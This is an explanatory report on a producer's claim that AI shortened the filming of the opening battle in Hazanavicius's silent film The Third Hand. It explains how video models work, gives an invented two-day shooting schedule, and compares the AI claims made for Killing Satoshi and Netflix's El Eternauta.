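# Michel Hazanavicius's use of AI in The Third Hand

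## The film and what was said about it

*The Third Hand* (*La Troisième Main*) is a silent fantasy film in colour by the French director Michel Hazanavicius, whose earlier silent film *The Artist* won five Oscars in 2012. It is set in the First World War and opens on a battlefield. In September 2026 Vincent Maraval, head of the French company Goodfellas, which sells the film's rights, said that the production had used artificial intelligence for this opening and that filming it took two days instead of ten. He was speaking at a meeting for film financiers at the San Sebastián film festival in Spain.

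The shoot had ended only weeks before, and the film was in post-production. Its French distributor, Studiocanal, plans to release it in 2027. Until then, hardly anyone outside the production can see the battle and judge how Hazanavicius made it. For now, the public evidence that the film used AI is a few sentences from Maraval.

Maraval's figures are in shooting days, the days of filming with cast and crew that producers use to measure a film's schedule. "AI" is a much looser term, but in discussions of film it now mostly means generative AI, software that produces new images, video, sound or text after training on many examples. Filmmakers can use it to make visual effects (VFX), which are images created or altered after filming, though digital artists made effects with other software for decades before generative AI existed. In the published quotations, Maraval said only "AI". He probably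 meant generative AI, but nobody has confirmed it.

### Ten days and two days

The trade paper Variety first reported the remarks. World of Reel's *Michel Hazanavicius Used AI to Shoot His WWI-Set ‘The Third Hand’* (2026) carried them on 22 September, and AV Club's *The Artist director used AI in new film, says producer* (2026), which credits Variety, followed a day later. Both include the same central quotation, in which Maraval said the film "starts on the battlefield in the First World War" and added, "Without AI, it's ten days of shooting. With it, it's two days." Because the wording matches, the two articles are best treated as a single source and not as confirmation of each other.

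The production could check the two-day figure against its daily schedules, but the ten-day figure is an estimate for a shoot that never took place, and how reliable it is depends on where Maraval got it. If Hazanavicius's team drew up a ten-day plan for the battle and later replaced it, the figure is fairly reliable. It may instead be what someone in the business would expect a battle of that size to take. It's also possible that the film could never have afforded ten days, and that without AI Hazanavicius would have shot a smaller battle or written a different opening. In that case, it would be odd to call the eight days a saving, because they were never in the schedule.

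Someone at the event pressed Maraval on the people who would have worked on those eight days. "It's the director's choice," Maraval answered. According to World of Reel, Maraval also argued that AI lets directors film some stories they couldn't otherwise afford to. Maraval said it would help if people used AI "to open our creativity and imagination", and that it could also make films "more profitable". AV Club paraphrases Maraval as saying that directors almost have to look to new technology because of the state of the film market, especially for a film that needs period sets and battle scenes.

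These answers are slightly at odds. If the market leaves directors no other way to put a war on screen, "the director's choice" was a fairly narrow one. Both answers could still be true, since Hazanavicius may have picked the method while other people set the budget that made it attractive. But producers normally approve a schedule and pay for it, so one person would seldom decide to change it by eight days, and Maraval's answer leaves the producers out.

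Maraval's answer also leaves the question about jobs largely unanswered. Neither article quotes the question itself, reports Maraval disputing that people lost work, or gives a number. AV Club treats the loss of jobs and pay as a definite result of the shorter shoot, while World of Reel writes that jobs were "likely lost".

### The audience in San Sebastián

Maraval spoke at the Creative Investors' Conference, which the San Sebastian Festival held for the fifth time on 22 and 23 September 2026. World of Reel's article is dated 22 September, so he must have spoken on the first day. The festival runs the conference with CAA Media Finance, the film-finance arm of the Hollywood talent agency CAA. Most of its guests are executives who decide which films get financed and which distributors get them. Screen Daily listed Efe Cakarel, the founder of the streaming service Mubi, executives from the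 American distributors Neon and A24, and producers such as Christine Vachon of Killer Films.

The festival's list also included Ryan Kavanaugh, who came for a company called Acme AI and VFX, and Ron Halpern of Studiocanal, which is both a producer of the film and its French distributor. The presence of an AI effects firm suggests that the organisers expected the subject to come up, but nothing public connects Acme with *The Third Hand* apart from an appearance at the same conference. Halpern was in a position to correct Maraval's figures and may have been in the building, but neither of the two articles quotes him.

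AI had also come up at the previous year's conference, where many executives said they used it to "create efficiencies" and kept it well away from the creative side of the business, Screen Daily reported in 2025. Maraval's example doesn't fit that division. Cutting ten days to two is an efficiency, but Maraval said AI had helped make the opening of a feature film, and defended its use on creative as well as financial grounds. One executive's remark isn't enough to show that the industry's position had changed in a year. Maraval may just have been more willing than others to talk about a particular film.

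### A seller's interest

AV Club's headline calls Goodfellas a "producer", but no published credit gives the company a share in the production of *The Third Hand*. Cineuropa's *Michel Hazanavicius’ The Third Hand now in post-production* (2026) names Les Compagnons du Cinéma as the producer and Goodfellas as the seller. AlloCiné's *Un peu à la manière de Dr Jekyll et Mr Hyde* (2026), from July, adds Studiocanal as a second producer. Goodfellas does produce other films as well as sell them, and AV Club's article calls it a "sales-production company".

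Goodfellas may have put money into the film. It is a sales agent, so it sells the film's rights to distributors in different countries, usually for a commission. Sales agents often pay the producer an advance against those sales, which the producer can spend on making the film. An agent that does this carries some of the risk without a producer's credit. Whether Goodfellas paid an advance isn't public.

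Goodfellas also seems to have joined the project fairly late. Cineuropa's *Michel Hazanavicius' The Third Hand receives an advance on earnings* reports that when France's national cinema centre, the CNC, awarded the film production funding earlier in 2026, Studiocanal was to handle both international sales and French distribution. By 23 September, Goodfellas was handling international sales. If it took over after the production had planned the battle, Maraval would know the ten-day figure only second-hand.

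But Maraval and Hazanavicius have made a film together. In the Festival de Cannes interview *Coupez ! (Final Cut), Michel Hazanavicius' tribute to the slaves of film shoots*, the director recalled working on a comedy about a film shoot during lockdown and talking about it with "the producer Vincent Maraval". Maraval recommended a Japanese student film, *One Cut of the Dead*, whose remake rights he had already bought. Hazanavicius watched it and offered to direct the remake, which became *Final Cut* and opened Cannes in 2022. So it's quite plausible that Maraval heard about the battle directly from Hazanavicius.

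As the film's seller, Goodfellas earns more when distributors pay more, and distributors will like a war film that looks more expensive than it was. Investors will like a method that shortens the most expensive part of production. Both are reasons to choose the most striking version of the numbers, and ten to two is a striking ratio. But the claim could also hurt the film. Jordan Ruimy, who wrote the World of Reel article, guessed that the Cannes festival might keep it out of competition to avoid a backlash. A company with a film still to launch has little reason to invent a use of AI. It therefore seems reasonable to believe that AI played a real part in the opening, but to be less sure of the exact ratio.

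### The story and the production

Hazanavicius adapted the film from Arthur Dreyfus's novel of the same title. He wrote the script with Thomas Cailley, who directed the fantasy drama *The Animal Kingdom*. Cineuropa counts the film as Hazanavicius's tenth feature. The cast includes François Civil, Bérénice Bejo, Rebecca Marder and Michel Fau. Bejo, Hazanavicius's partner, has now worked with him on eight films.

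Filming began on 8 June 2026 with a budget of €14.2 million, Roche (2026) reported a month later in *Les Compagnons du cinéma / Studiocanal*. Le Film français' *Pictanovo* lists Hazanavicius among the recipients of production aid from a regional film fund, whose committee met on 2 July. The aid was presumably for *The Third Hand*, which was shooting at the time. Le Film français' *Fin de tournage pour le nouveau long métrage de Michel Hazanavicius* announced the end of the shoot in early September.

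The €14.2 million budget became public a month into filming. By then the production had very probably decided how to handle the battle, since a decision of that size shapes the schedule from the start. If so, the figure accounts for the planned use of AI. No budget has been published for a version without it, so the effect of AI on the cost can't be calculated from the total.

The shooting period, from 8 June to early September, is about twelve weeks. Nobody has published the number of shooting days, but Hazanavicius's earlier film *Final Cut* offers a comparison. It took six weeks to shoot, which the director told the Festival de Cannes was "rather short", with four-fifths of it filmed in one place. At five days a week, that is about thirty shooting days, and a ten-day opening battle would have used up a third of them. *The Third Hand* had more time, but its planners would still have had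 good reason to look closely at the opening.

Published plot summaries differ on who the hero is and where he is wounded. Both English-language articles on Maraval's remarks describe a young French soldier who is wounded in battle and wakes in a laboratory, where a mad scientist has attached a German hand to his belly. AlloCiné's synopsis instead describes a 14-year-old boy wounded in a bombardment near Besançon, a city in eastern France that lay behind the front. A man who performs horrible transplants takes him into a cellar, where a third hand starts to grow from his navel. Cineuropa's earlier report on the film's funding also describes a 14-year-old boy but doesn't name the place.

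Hazanavicius's own summary is closer to the version about the soldier. At a French film-industry event in late September 2025, he described a soldier wounded at Verdun, where the French and German armies fought for most of 1916. In his account, it is the scientist who is German. AlloCiné later printed these remarks beside the synopsis about the boy. Nobody involved has explained the difference, but most likely the boy comes from the novel or an early draft and the hero grew older as the script developed. Civil is in his mid-thirties, so if he plays the wounded man, the hero can hardly be 14.

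Which account of the plot is correct has some bearing on the AI claim. A scene of a boy caught by shellfire near a provincial city needs explosions, ruins and perhaps a few other people. An infantry attack at Verdun could need trenches, a ruined landscape and hundreds of soldiers in period uniform. Ten days would be a lot for the scene with the boy but unsurprising for the attack. Maraval's phrase about starting "on the battlefield" fits the soldier better, though it is weak evidence.

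Hazanavicius has been much clearer about what the story means. The hand is extremely violent. It sometimes saves the soldier's life, but it also makes him an outcast. The director called this a sort of allegory of the violence that others put into people who have been to war, which they must then live with, and of how a person carries the enemy within. He described the script as a tragedy disguised as a fantasy film, a little in the manner of Jekyll and Hyde. On that account, the rest of the story depends on the battle scene, because it is where the violence enters the man. Whatever AI contributed was to this scene, and its images have to convey most of the meaning because there is no spoken dialogue to explain it afterwards.

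### What nobody has disclosed

World of Reel's article describes the film as one that "openly replaced eight days of battlefield shooting with AI". That is the natural way to read Maraval, but it goes further than the quotation. Maraval compared two lengths of shoot and didn't explain how one became the other. Software might have generated whole shots, or multiplied a small group of actors into an army, or helped the crew plan so closely that they filmed faster. Each would fit the words, and each would mean something different for the people on set and for what the audience sees. Several facts would narrow this down, and none of them is public:

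- Which tool the production used, and whether it was generative AI at all.
- Who did the work. It could have been an outside effects company, a specialist AI firm or a few people inside the production.
- How many shots the opening contains, how long it runs, and how many of its shots involved AI.
- What the crew filmed during the two days, and what software produced afterwards. This includes whether the soldiers on screen are actors, extras (people hired by the day to fill a scene) or generated figures.
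- How much time and money the sequence took in post-production. Days that disappear from a shoot can come back as weeks of work at a computer, and Maraval's comparison covers only the shoot.
- Who arrived at the figure of ten days, and when.

Some of these questions may not have had final answers in September, because the film was still in post-production and Hazanavicius could still add, replace or cut generated shots.

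AV Club noted that Hazanavicius wasn't at the conference. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a public response from him, Les Compagnons du Cinéma or Studiocanal, although a comment in a French interview or trade paper would be easy to miss. The apparent silence is weak evidence, because directors usually talk about how they made a film when it comes out, and this one is months from release. The lack of a denial slightly supports Maraval's claim, since the claim named a famous director and spread quickly.

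There is no known earlier statement by Hazanavicius on AI. AV Club grouped the director with Steven Soderbergh, Paul Schrader and other filmmakers who have taken up the technology, but it relied on Maraval's remark, not on anything Hazanavicius has said. The closest thing to a personal view is the 2022 interview about *Final Cut*, which both supporters and critics of AI in film could quote. Hazanavicius spoke warmly there of the group energy on a set and of five weeks' rehearsal with the actors and the camera operator, but also said it would have been almost embarrassing to make that film too expensively or at too great a length. Those remarks were about a comedy in which a film crew struggles through a low-budget zombie picture, and it is unclear how far they apply to a war film with a €14.2 million budget.

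## How AI can shorten the filming of a battle

No source describes how Hazanavicius's team used AI on the battle. The possibilities depend on what makes a battle slow to film and how the software of 2026 could speed it up. Maraval spoke of two days of shooting, so the crew presumably filmed at least part of the opening with a camera.

### Where the shooting days go

Much of the work on a conventionally filmed battle happens before shooting starts. A construction crew can spend weeks digging trenches, propping them up with timber and covering a field with mud and barbed wire. The cast and main crew aren't there yet, so a smaller trench saves money but does little to shorten the shoot.

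A take in a battle scene often lasts less than a minute, and crews spend most of the shooting day preparing the extras and explosives. Extras arrive hours before the camera runs to be fitted with uniforms, boots, helmets and packs, and to have dirt applied. Armourers hand out the rifles and check them one by one. Meanwhile, technicians bury charges, mark the ground where nobody may step and run cables back to a firing board. An assistant director walks the extras along their routes, first slowly and then at speed, and someone briefs everyone on safety.

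Then the crew has to put everything back. Technicians look for charges that failed to go off and bury new ones. Others rake over the footprints, swap soaked uniforms and reload the rifles, while the extras walk back to where they started. Suppose each round of preparing, filming and resetting takes 45 minutes, an invented but plausible figure. Three takes from each of three camera positions make nine rounds, or six and three-quarter hours. Filming one moment of the attack therefore takes most of a day and produces a few minutes of footage. Running several cameras at once saves some time, but they get into each other's shots and the light rarely suits all of them.

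Filmmakers could shorten the filming of a battle long before generative AI. A crew can film the same fifty extras in several parts of a field, and artists can then combine the footage into what looks like a single shot, which is called compositing. For *The Lord of the Rings*, Peter Jackson's effects team filled battlefields with thousands of simulated fighters. For *Gladiator*, Ridley Scott's crew built part of the Colosseum and digital artists added the rest, which is called set extension. Artists have also added explosions after filming for decades, which removes the slowest part of resetting for another take.

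This makes Maraval's phrase "without AI" ambiguous. If the ten-day estimate assumed hundreds of extras and real explosions, older effects could have saved some of the eight days, and AI deserves only part of the credit. If the estimate already included digital crowds, the eight days were saved in addition to whatever those crowds had saved. The older methods need artists to model, animate and light each element, and a €14.2 million film may not have been able to afford many such shots. It's quite possible that AI mainly made familiar effects affordable for more of the sequence.

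### How a video model works

A video model is a generative AI system that produces or alters moving images from text, pictures or existing footage. Most current ones work on a highly compressed version of the video rather than directly on its pixels, and a separate network, the decoder, turns the result back into pictures.

In the part of its system that sharpens the picture, Kandinsky Lab's *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026) compresses 121 frames, about five seconds of video, into 31 steps in time, and each block of 16 by 16 pixels into one cell of 64 numbers. A clip of that length at 768 by 512 pixels holds about 143 million colour values, and its compressed version holds about 3 million numbers. Other models compress the picture less. *SCOPE* (2026), which simulates shooter games, starts from a model that compresses by a factor of four in time and eight in both width and height.

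Reducing the computation this way also loses fine detail. The face of a soldier at the back of an attack may be no bigger than a single cell. The decoder has very little information about that face, so it must fill in something plausible. This is probably one reason small faces in generated crowds smear or change.

Engineers train the main network with a method called flow matching. They take a compressed training video, mix it with random noise, and have the network estimate the direction that leads from the noise to the video. *VoRTeC* (2026) gives the training objective in its simplest form. With a term for guidance, of the kind that *SEDiT* (2026) includes, it reads:

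$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_1,\,c}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\rVert^2\,\right],\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

- $x_1$ is the compressed training video, a long list of numbers.
- $x_0$ is a list of the same length filled with random noise.
- $t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At 0 there is only noise and at 1 only video.
- $x_t$ is the mixture that the network receives.
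- $c$ is the guidance, such as a caption or a first frame.
- $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, of which there are often billions.
- $x_1-x_0$ is the correct answer, the straight line from this noise to this video.
- $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ adds up the squared errors, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages them over many videos, noise samples and values of $t$.
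- $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is the resulting average error, which training reduces by adjusting $\theta$.

For example, one number in the list might be −0.4 in the noise and 0.8 in the real video, so the correct output is 1.2. At $t=0.25$, its value in the mixture is −0.1. The network receives this value along with the rest of the mixture and the guidance. If it outputs 1.0, the squared error is 0.04.

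To make a new clip, the software starts from pure noise, has the network estimate a direction, moves a small step that way and repeats. *Self-Refining Video Sampling* (2026) writes each step as the current position plus the step length times the estimated direction. Older diffusion models also turn noise into pictures, but the survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) says they usually follow a curved path. Another survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), notes that nearly straight paths can need fewer steps. Kandinsky Lab reduced its fast version to ten runs of the network per clip.

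The training objective only compares the network's output with training videos. It has no term for gravity, the weight of a rifle, or whether a soldier is the same man from one clip to the next. Models still learn a lot of this, because real footage obeys physics and real people keep their faces, but they don't learn it reliably. The choice of training material also matters. Kandinsky Lab excluded clips containing cuts when it assembled its 20 million video scenes. A network trained only on unbroken shots gets no examples of how a face or a trench should look after a cut.

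### How filmmakers guide the model

Filmmakers can use a written description to request a charge at dawn, but they can't easily use it to put one man on the third ladder at the fourth second. When they need that kind of control, they add other inputs.

A video model can take a finished picture as the first frame and set it in motion. In *Kandinsky 6.0 Video*, a mask of ones and zeros marks which frame to keep and which to generate. When the researchers set the whole mask to one, the model almost stopped generating. When they changed the position label on the supplied frame, that frame shaped a later part of the clip instead. An artist could in principle use this to set how a shot looks at a chosen moment, such as when a shell lands.

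A mask can also limit the model's changes to one area of the frame, such as the sky above a trench. Depth guidance uses a greyscale video in which brightness shows how far each point is from the camera. It preserves the layout and the camera move but does not determine how surfaces look. *Neural Rendering Compiler* (2026) supplied depth videos to the Wan 2.2 model and set the control strength, which governs how closely the output follows the depth, to 0.5. For body pose, software reduces a performer to a moving stick figure, and the model draws a soldier who makes the same movements.

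Filmmakers can use these tools in three main ways, which differ a lot in how much a crew still has to film.

### Generating whole shots

A shot generated entirely by a video model adds nothing to the shooting schedule except perhaps an hour to photograph uniforms, faces and the set as references. This makes the method attractive for shots without a leading actor, such as an aerial view of the front or guns firing on the horizon.

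ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) shows what a strong model could do shortly before *The Third Hand* went into production. It accepted up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips as references, and generated clips of four to fifteen seconds. In the company's own tests of clips made from text, evaluators found the motion usable in 98% of cases and satisfactory in 67%. They found that the picture followed the instructions usably in 85% of cases and satisfactorily in 51%. A director with a particular composition in mind would therefore have needed several attempts at many shots. Artists then have to pick the best attempt, trim it, repair deformed hands or rifles, and match its colour and grain to the camera footage.

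AI video's biggest weakness is probably continuity between shots. *CAST-Bench* (2026) tested Seedance 2.0, Wan 2.7 and Kling 3.0 on prompts with different numbers of shots. All three models' scores dropped most between one shot and two, then rose and fell by smaller amounts. The test covers sound as well as picture, so part of the drop may not matter for a silent film. But users also complain about the pictures. *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, published by the Chinese trade site DoNews in November 2026, reports that a character's face can change completely between shots, and that viewers spot AI most easily in fights because the blows lack force. Weak blows are a bigger problem for a bayonet charge than for a distant line of infantry.

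A crowded frame also causes a problem with faces. *MultiBinder* (2026) is about what its title calls "identity leakage", where one person's features appear on another. Few viewers would notice this among anonymous soldiers, but it would be obvious if François Civil's features appeared on the man beside him.

Resolution was also a limit, though it has eased quickly. *Sci-VBench* (2026) tested models released between September 2025 and June 2026, most of the commercial ones at 1280 by 720 pixels in clips of 8 to 15 seconds. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels. Software can enlarge a smaller frame, but it has to generate the missing detail, which may flicker from one frame to the next.

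By mid-November 2026, Seedance 2.5 could produce 4K clips of up to thirty seconds, according to *即梦 Seedance 2.5 大升级，AI 视频生成终于有了自己的 4K 生产线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The clips have 10-bit colour, with 1,024 levels for each primary colour instead of ordinary video's 256, which helps prevent visible bands in smoke and pale skies. The reviewer advised settling the framing and rhythm in cheap, low-resolution drafts and paying for 4K only at the end.

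Hazanavicius had finished shooting more than two months before that article. Whoever approved a two-day schedule for the battle probably planned around the weaker tools available that spring, or gambled that better ones would arrive. The effects team, however, could still switch to newer models during post-production.

### Filling out real footage

The crew can instead film a small part of the battle and generate the rest with software. Effects artists call the filmed part a plate, meaning real footage that they will combine with other images. A plate might show the lead actor and forty extras in a short stretch of trench. Artists then mask the sky and the edges of the frame, and an AI model fills those areas with more trench, more soldiers and a burning horizon.

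The crew still has to film the actors, the mud they touch and the light on their faces, because the audience will look at these closely. It no longer needs hundreds of extras or an explosive charge for every blast in the background. Resets between takes are much shorter because the ground around forty people can be raked quickly.

The work afterwards is ordinary compositing with some new tools. A model that alters part of a frame often passes the whole frame through its compression, which can subtly change an actor's face. Compositors therefore usually cut the actor out of the original footage and lay the cut-out, called a matte, over the result. Making a matte by hand around hair or barbed wire is slow. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026) lists a tool, added on 13 November, that makes a matte and a separate transparency layer from any video.

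This method tends to go wrong where the filmed and generated parts of the image meet. Smoke drifting from the real trench into the generated field has to keep the same speed and density. If the camera moves, the added landscape must shift exactly as a real one would, and a model that only imitates the look of such shifts may let the horizon slide. A real explosion briefly lights up nearby faces, so if the crew filmed without a flash on set, artists have to paint that light onto the actors to match a generated explosion. A well-prepared crew would probably bring a lamp that flashes on cue, which is much cheaper than a buried charge.

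Continuity is easier to maintain than with generated shots because the same actor was filmed in the same uniform each time. This method seems the most likely basis for the sequence in *The Third Hand*, partly for that reason and partly because Maraval spoke of two days of filming. But this is an inference from one sentence, and a mixture of methods is at least as plausible as a single one.

### Transforming rough footage

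In the remaining method, rough footage determines where everything goes and the model supplies the appearance. A dozen performers in plain clothes might run across a field while the camera follows them, and the model would turn them into infantry under fire. The crew has to get the movement and the camera work right but can leave out most of the costumes, all of the explosives and much of the set. An artist can also make the footage without a camera by animating simple figures in a 3D program.

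*ProxyGenBench* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested that last version with five video models, including Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0 and Wan 3.0. Its 312 test cases were drawn from 60 scenes, and most included a coarse video showing the layout, movement and order of events. An AI model then scored the results against checklists.

The coarse videos helped. When the researchers compared the same scene with and without one, the score for keeping objects in the right places across cuts rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and the score for actions following on correctly rose from 0.89 to 1.00. The comparisons used only 14 and 22 pairs of clips.

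Getting everything right at once was much harder. The researchers set twelve structural checks for each case, and in the cases without a separate sound input, the five models passed all twelve only 7% to 17% of the time. Such low rates are possible even if a model does well on each check. A model that passed each one 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all twelve only 14% of the time. Still, a trench attack contains many more than twelve things a director might care about, and artists would have to fix the mistakes or generate the shot again.

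Tang and colleagues also found that as the guiding video became more detailed, all five models followed its structure better but did worse at turning it into a natural, finished picture. In a bakery scene, for example, the crude shapes of the doughnuts in the guiding video could mislead the model. A film crew would probably face a similar trade-off. A model that follows the performers closely may leave traces of their tracksuits under the uniforms, while one that follows them loosely may change their acting.

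Even if the AI follows the movement, it may still give a figure the wrong appearance. In the bakery scene, a violinist's clothes changed from one shot to the next. A similar error in a battle could give a French soldier a German helmet halfway through the attack, which would be especially bad in a story about a Frenchman with a German hand on his belly.

### An invented two-day schedule

The following schedule is invented and doesn't describe the filming of *The Third Hand*. It assumes fifteen shots, 25 metres of finished trench, forty extras and two nine-hour working days. The last column gives estimates of how long each shot might take with a few hundred extras, real explosions and no effects added later.

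| Shot and time in the schedule | What the crew films | What artists and software add | Days by conventional means |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day one** | | | |
| 1. Men wait in the trench at dawn (1.5 hours) | Forty extras in the real trench | More trench, more men, the sky | ½ |
| 2–3. The hero's face; an officer's watch and whistle (1.5 hours) | Everything | Nothing | ¼ |
| 4. The men climb out, seen from behind (2 hours) | Forty extras, three takes | Hundreds of men on both sides, shell bursts ahead | 1 |
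| 5. The camera moves along the trench as they go over (2 hours) | The same extras twice, in different positions | The second group behind the first, smoke | 1 |
| 6. The man beside the hero falls (1 hour) | The hero and a stunt performer | Bullet strikes, flying earth | ½ |
| Reference photographs (1 hour) | Uniforms, faces, ground, light | | |
| **Day two** | | | |
| 7. The hero runs towards the camera (2 hours) | The hero, ten extras, soil thrown up by compressed air | Shell bursts, ranks of men behind | 1 |
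| 8. The German line, seen over the hero's shoulder (1 hour) | The hero's back | Wire, trench, gunfire | ½ |
| 9. The whole attack from high ground (1 hour) | Twenty performers walking the routes | A full attack, made from the rough footage | 1½ |
| 10. A German machine-gun crew (1 hour) | Six extras who changed uniform during shot 9 | The gun position and landscape | ½ |
| 11. A blast throws the hero (2.5 hours) | A stunt performer on a cable, one real charge, two takes | A bigger explosion; artists erase the cable | 1 |
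| 12. The hero on the ground, close (1 hour) | Everything | Nothing | ¼ |
| Smoke and mud against black cloth (½ hour) | Material for compositing | | |
| **No camera** | | | |
| 13–15. The front from the air; distant guns; craters under smoke | Nothing | The whole of each shot | 2 |

The last column totals ten days, but another planner could get six or fifteen from the same list. The schedule therefore shows that Maraval's ratio is feasible but can't confirm that it's accurate.

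The biggest time savings come from the shots with the most people and the fewest recognisable faces. Shot 9 and the three generated shots take three and a half days of the ten-day conventional shoot, but one hour of the two-day version. The close-ups save almost no time, because a crew needs about as long to light and film an actor's face whatever software it uses later. Artists could do much of the work in shots 1, 4 and 5 with older effects, so AI doesn't account for all the time saved, even in this invented example.

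A two-day plan also leaves little room for delays. The crew loses a quarter of its time if rain ruins one morning, and if the stunt in shot 11 fails twice, shot 12 may have to wait for a third day. The director must decide beforehand which parts of each frame will be real, because the crew can't film a missing plate once the extras have left and the trench is filled in. Twelve of the fifteen shots also need work after the shoot, and the amount would depend mainly on how often the model's first attempts were good enough.

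### What a film without dialogue makes easier

Nobody has said that the lack of spoken dialogue influenced the use of AI on this film. It probably helped, though.

The clearest advantage of a silent film is that nobody's lips have to match spoken words. *Seedance 2.0* lists lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers as a remaining fault, and an officer shouting orders down a trench would be such a scene. A silent film can show him shouting and put the words on a title card or leave them to the viewer's imagination. The models also have one less input to handle. When Tang and colleagues included cases with separate sound recordings, only 2% to 8% passed every structural check, although those were different cases, so the comparison is rough.

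Shots without dialogue are also easier to edit. A line of dialogue limits how long a shot can be and which shots can surround it. Without one, an editor can keep the best two seconds of a generated clip, drop the moment when a rifle bends, and cut to another shot. Battle scenes suit short shots, which hide many faults.

The crew doesn't need to record voices cleanly on set. Hazanavicius could call out directions during a take, as directors did in the silent era, and wind machines or generators could run next to the camera. That saves some retakes with or without AI, so it may account for a little of the speed that Maraval credited to the software.

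The lack of dialogue also makes a stiff expression or an odd movement harder to hide, because viewers of a silent film watch faces and gestures closely and have no spoken lines to distract them. That is a good reason to film the hero with a real camera and keep the generated soldiers at a distance.

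## What other productions found when they used AI

Several other productions can help us judge Maraval's claim, but only Doug Liman's *Killing Satoshi* has a published number of shooting days. The others mainly show how long the AI work took after filming, whether the director kept it, and whether anyone noticed it.

### Twenty days in a grey room

*Killing Satoshi* is a thriller about the search for the inventor of Bitcoin, with Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot and Pete Davidson. Doug Liman, who directed *The Bourne Identity*, filmed all of it in London in 20 days, according to *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie*, by a reporter for TheWrap who visited the set in March 2026. The AI company behind the film is Acme AI & FX. Its co-founder Ryan Kavanaugh, who also produced the film, attended the San Sebastián conference where Maraval spoke.

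The producers misleadingly bill it as the first "fully-generated, studio-quality AI feature film". The actors performed their scenes in the costumes that will appear on screen, and AI supplies their surroundings and the lighting.

The production designer, Oliver Scholl, started on the sets in October, months before the shoot. He used drawings, 3D models and reference pictures, much as he would for any film. His team then fed these images into the AI, which generated virtual versions of the sets, and the cinematographer, Henry Braham, lit each scene inside the program. For the shoot, the producers converted a former car showroom and wrapped the stage in grey screen, after tests with the usual blue and green gave poor results. Builders made simple stairs and platforms for the actors to stand on. Overhead lamps lit everything evenly, and the walls had large X's where the backgrounds would go.

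This removes most of the waiting from a shooting day, because nobody has to move lamps between camera positions, dress a set or drive to the next location. Affleck told TheWrap that it felt more like acting in a Broadway play than in a giant event film.

The script of Liman's *Killing Satoshi* has about 200 locations, from Antarctica to Las Vegas, and the crew covered an average of ten per day of filming. A conventional crew would struggle to manage more than two or three a day, even within one city, so much of the time saved was probably travel and set-up. *The Third Hand* opens on a single battlefield, which involves little travel, so its crew would have had to save time on extras, explosives and resets instead. *Killing Satoshi* is therefore some evidence that a very short shoot is feasible in general, but weaker evidence that a battle can be filmed that quickly.

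#### The work that moved to post-production

Post-production followed the 20-day shoot and lasted 30 weeks, with 55 AI artists. If all 55 worked five days a week throughout, they worked 8,250 days in total, compared with at most 2,000 for the 100-person shoot crew. Some artists probably joined late or left early, but even if only 14 were working at any one time, they would have worked slightly more days than the shoot crew.

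A conventional version would also have needed a lot of visual effects, so these figures can't show whether the total work rose or fell. They do show that the length of a shoot is a poor measure of the size of the job. The "20 days" figure leaves out most of the labour that went into the pictures, as does Maraval's "two days".

#### A saving against a film nobody would have made

Doug Liman's film cost $70 million. Kavanaugh said the producers had calculated that making it "practically" would cost over $300 million. TheWrap's *Doug Liman’s AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* reports that they haven't published that budget and that Kavanaugh declined to break down the $70 million. The article notes that the dinosaur film *Jurassic World: Rebirth* cost $180 million.

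The larger figure depends on filming at all 200 locations, and most directors would have cut the script before paying for that. The A.V. Club's *Reports from Doug Liman's Big Gray AI Movie Box sound bleak* describes the scope as one most filmmakers would dismiss as impractical. Kavanaugh makes a similar argument, that no studio would have approved the film at 300 million dollars. If so, AI let the producers make a film with 200 locations when the realistic alternative was one with perhaps thirty, or no film at all, and nobody actually saved 230 million dollars. Maraval's ten days may also depend on a comparison with a version that would never have been made.

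The producers also haven't said how many days a conventional shoot would have taken, so there is no before-and-after figure like "ten to two". Kavanaugh did say the cast and crew received "full freight", meaning what they would have earned on a shoot of standard length. If so, the shorter schedule saved less on wages than the number of days suggests. He called the method "a function of cutting time" and not of cutting jobs. TheWrap doubted this because a film without real sets needs fewer builders and drivers and a smaller camera team.

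#### What the producers promised the actors

Kavanaugh said that "the performances are the performances" and that the AI builds everything else around them. Gadot also "absolutely did not want" AI to play any part in her acting, according to Loving (2026) in *Gal Gadot Defends Starring in AI Movie With Casey Affleck*. But the casting notice had let producers modify performances with generative AI, as InsideHook reports in *Why Is a High-Profile Bitcoin Biopic Planning to Use Generative AI?* The promise to leave performances alone may have come later, or it may have applied only to the stars.

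If actors are filmed under flat white light for a scene set at sunset, software has to change the light on their faces afterward. It could leave every expression alone and still alter almost every pixel of skin. A battle lit by shell bursts would raise the same problem, so it is worth using a flashing lamp on set.

The film, now titled simply *Bitcoin*, was still in production in September 2026, according to naTemat's *Film "Bitcoin" jeszcze nie powstał, a już oburza*. Its makers therefore described the savings before anyone could judge the pictures, and they had both a film and an AI service to sell.

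### Netflix's figures are about post-production

Netflix's best-known claim about AI's speed concerns *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series. On an earnings call in July 2025, co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said its makers wanted to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. According to TVBEurope's *Netflix leadership discusses TF1 deal*, a Netflix effects team helped them do it with AI tools, and they finished the sequence "10 times faster" than they could have with conventional visual effects.

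The tenfold gain is even larger than Maraval's, but it applies only to post-production. A television crew would not have demolished a real building in Buenos Aires, so the alternative was for artists to create the collapse with older software. The figure doesn't cover shooting days, and the crew may have spent just as long filming the street and the actors as it would have without AI.

Sarandos also didn't say how many hours, shots or artists were involved. Ten times faster could mean five days instead of fifty, or one day instead of ten. It could also refer to elapsed time rather than the amount of work, since a larger team finishes sooner. As with Maraval's ten days, the slow version never happened, so someone at Netflix must have estimated how long it would have taken. Effects companies routinely make such estimates when they bid for work, so this one could be decent, but nobody outside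 Netflix can check it.

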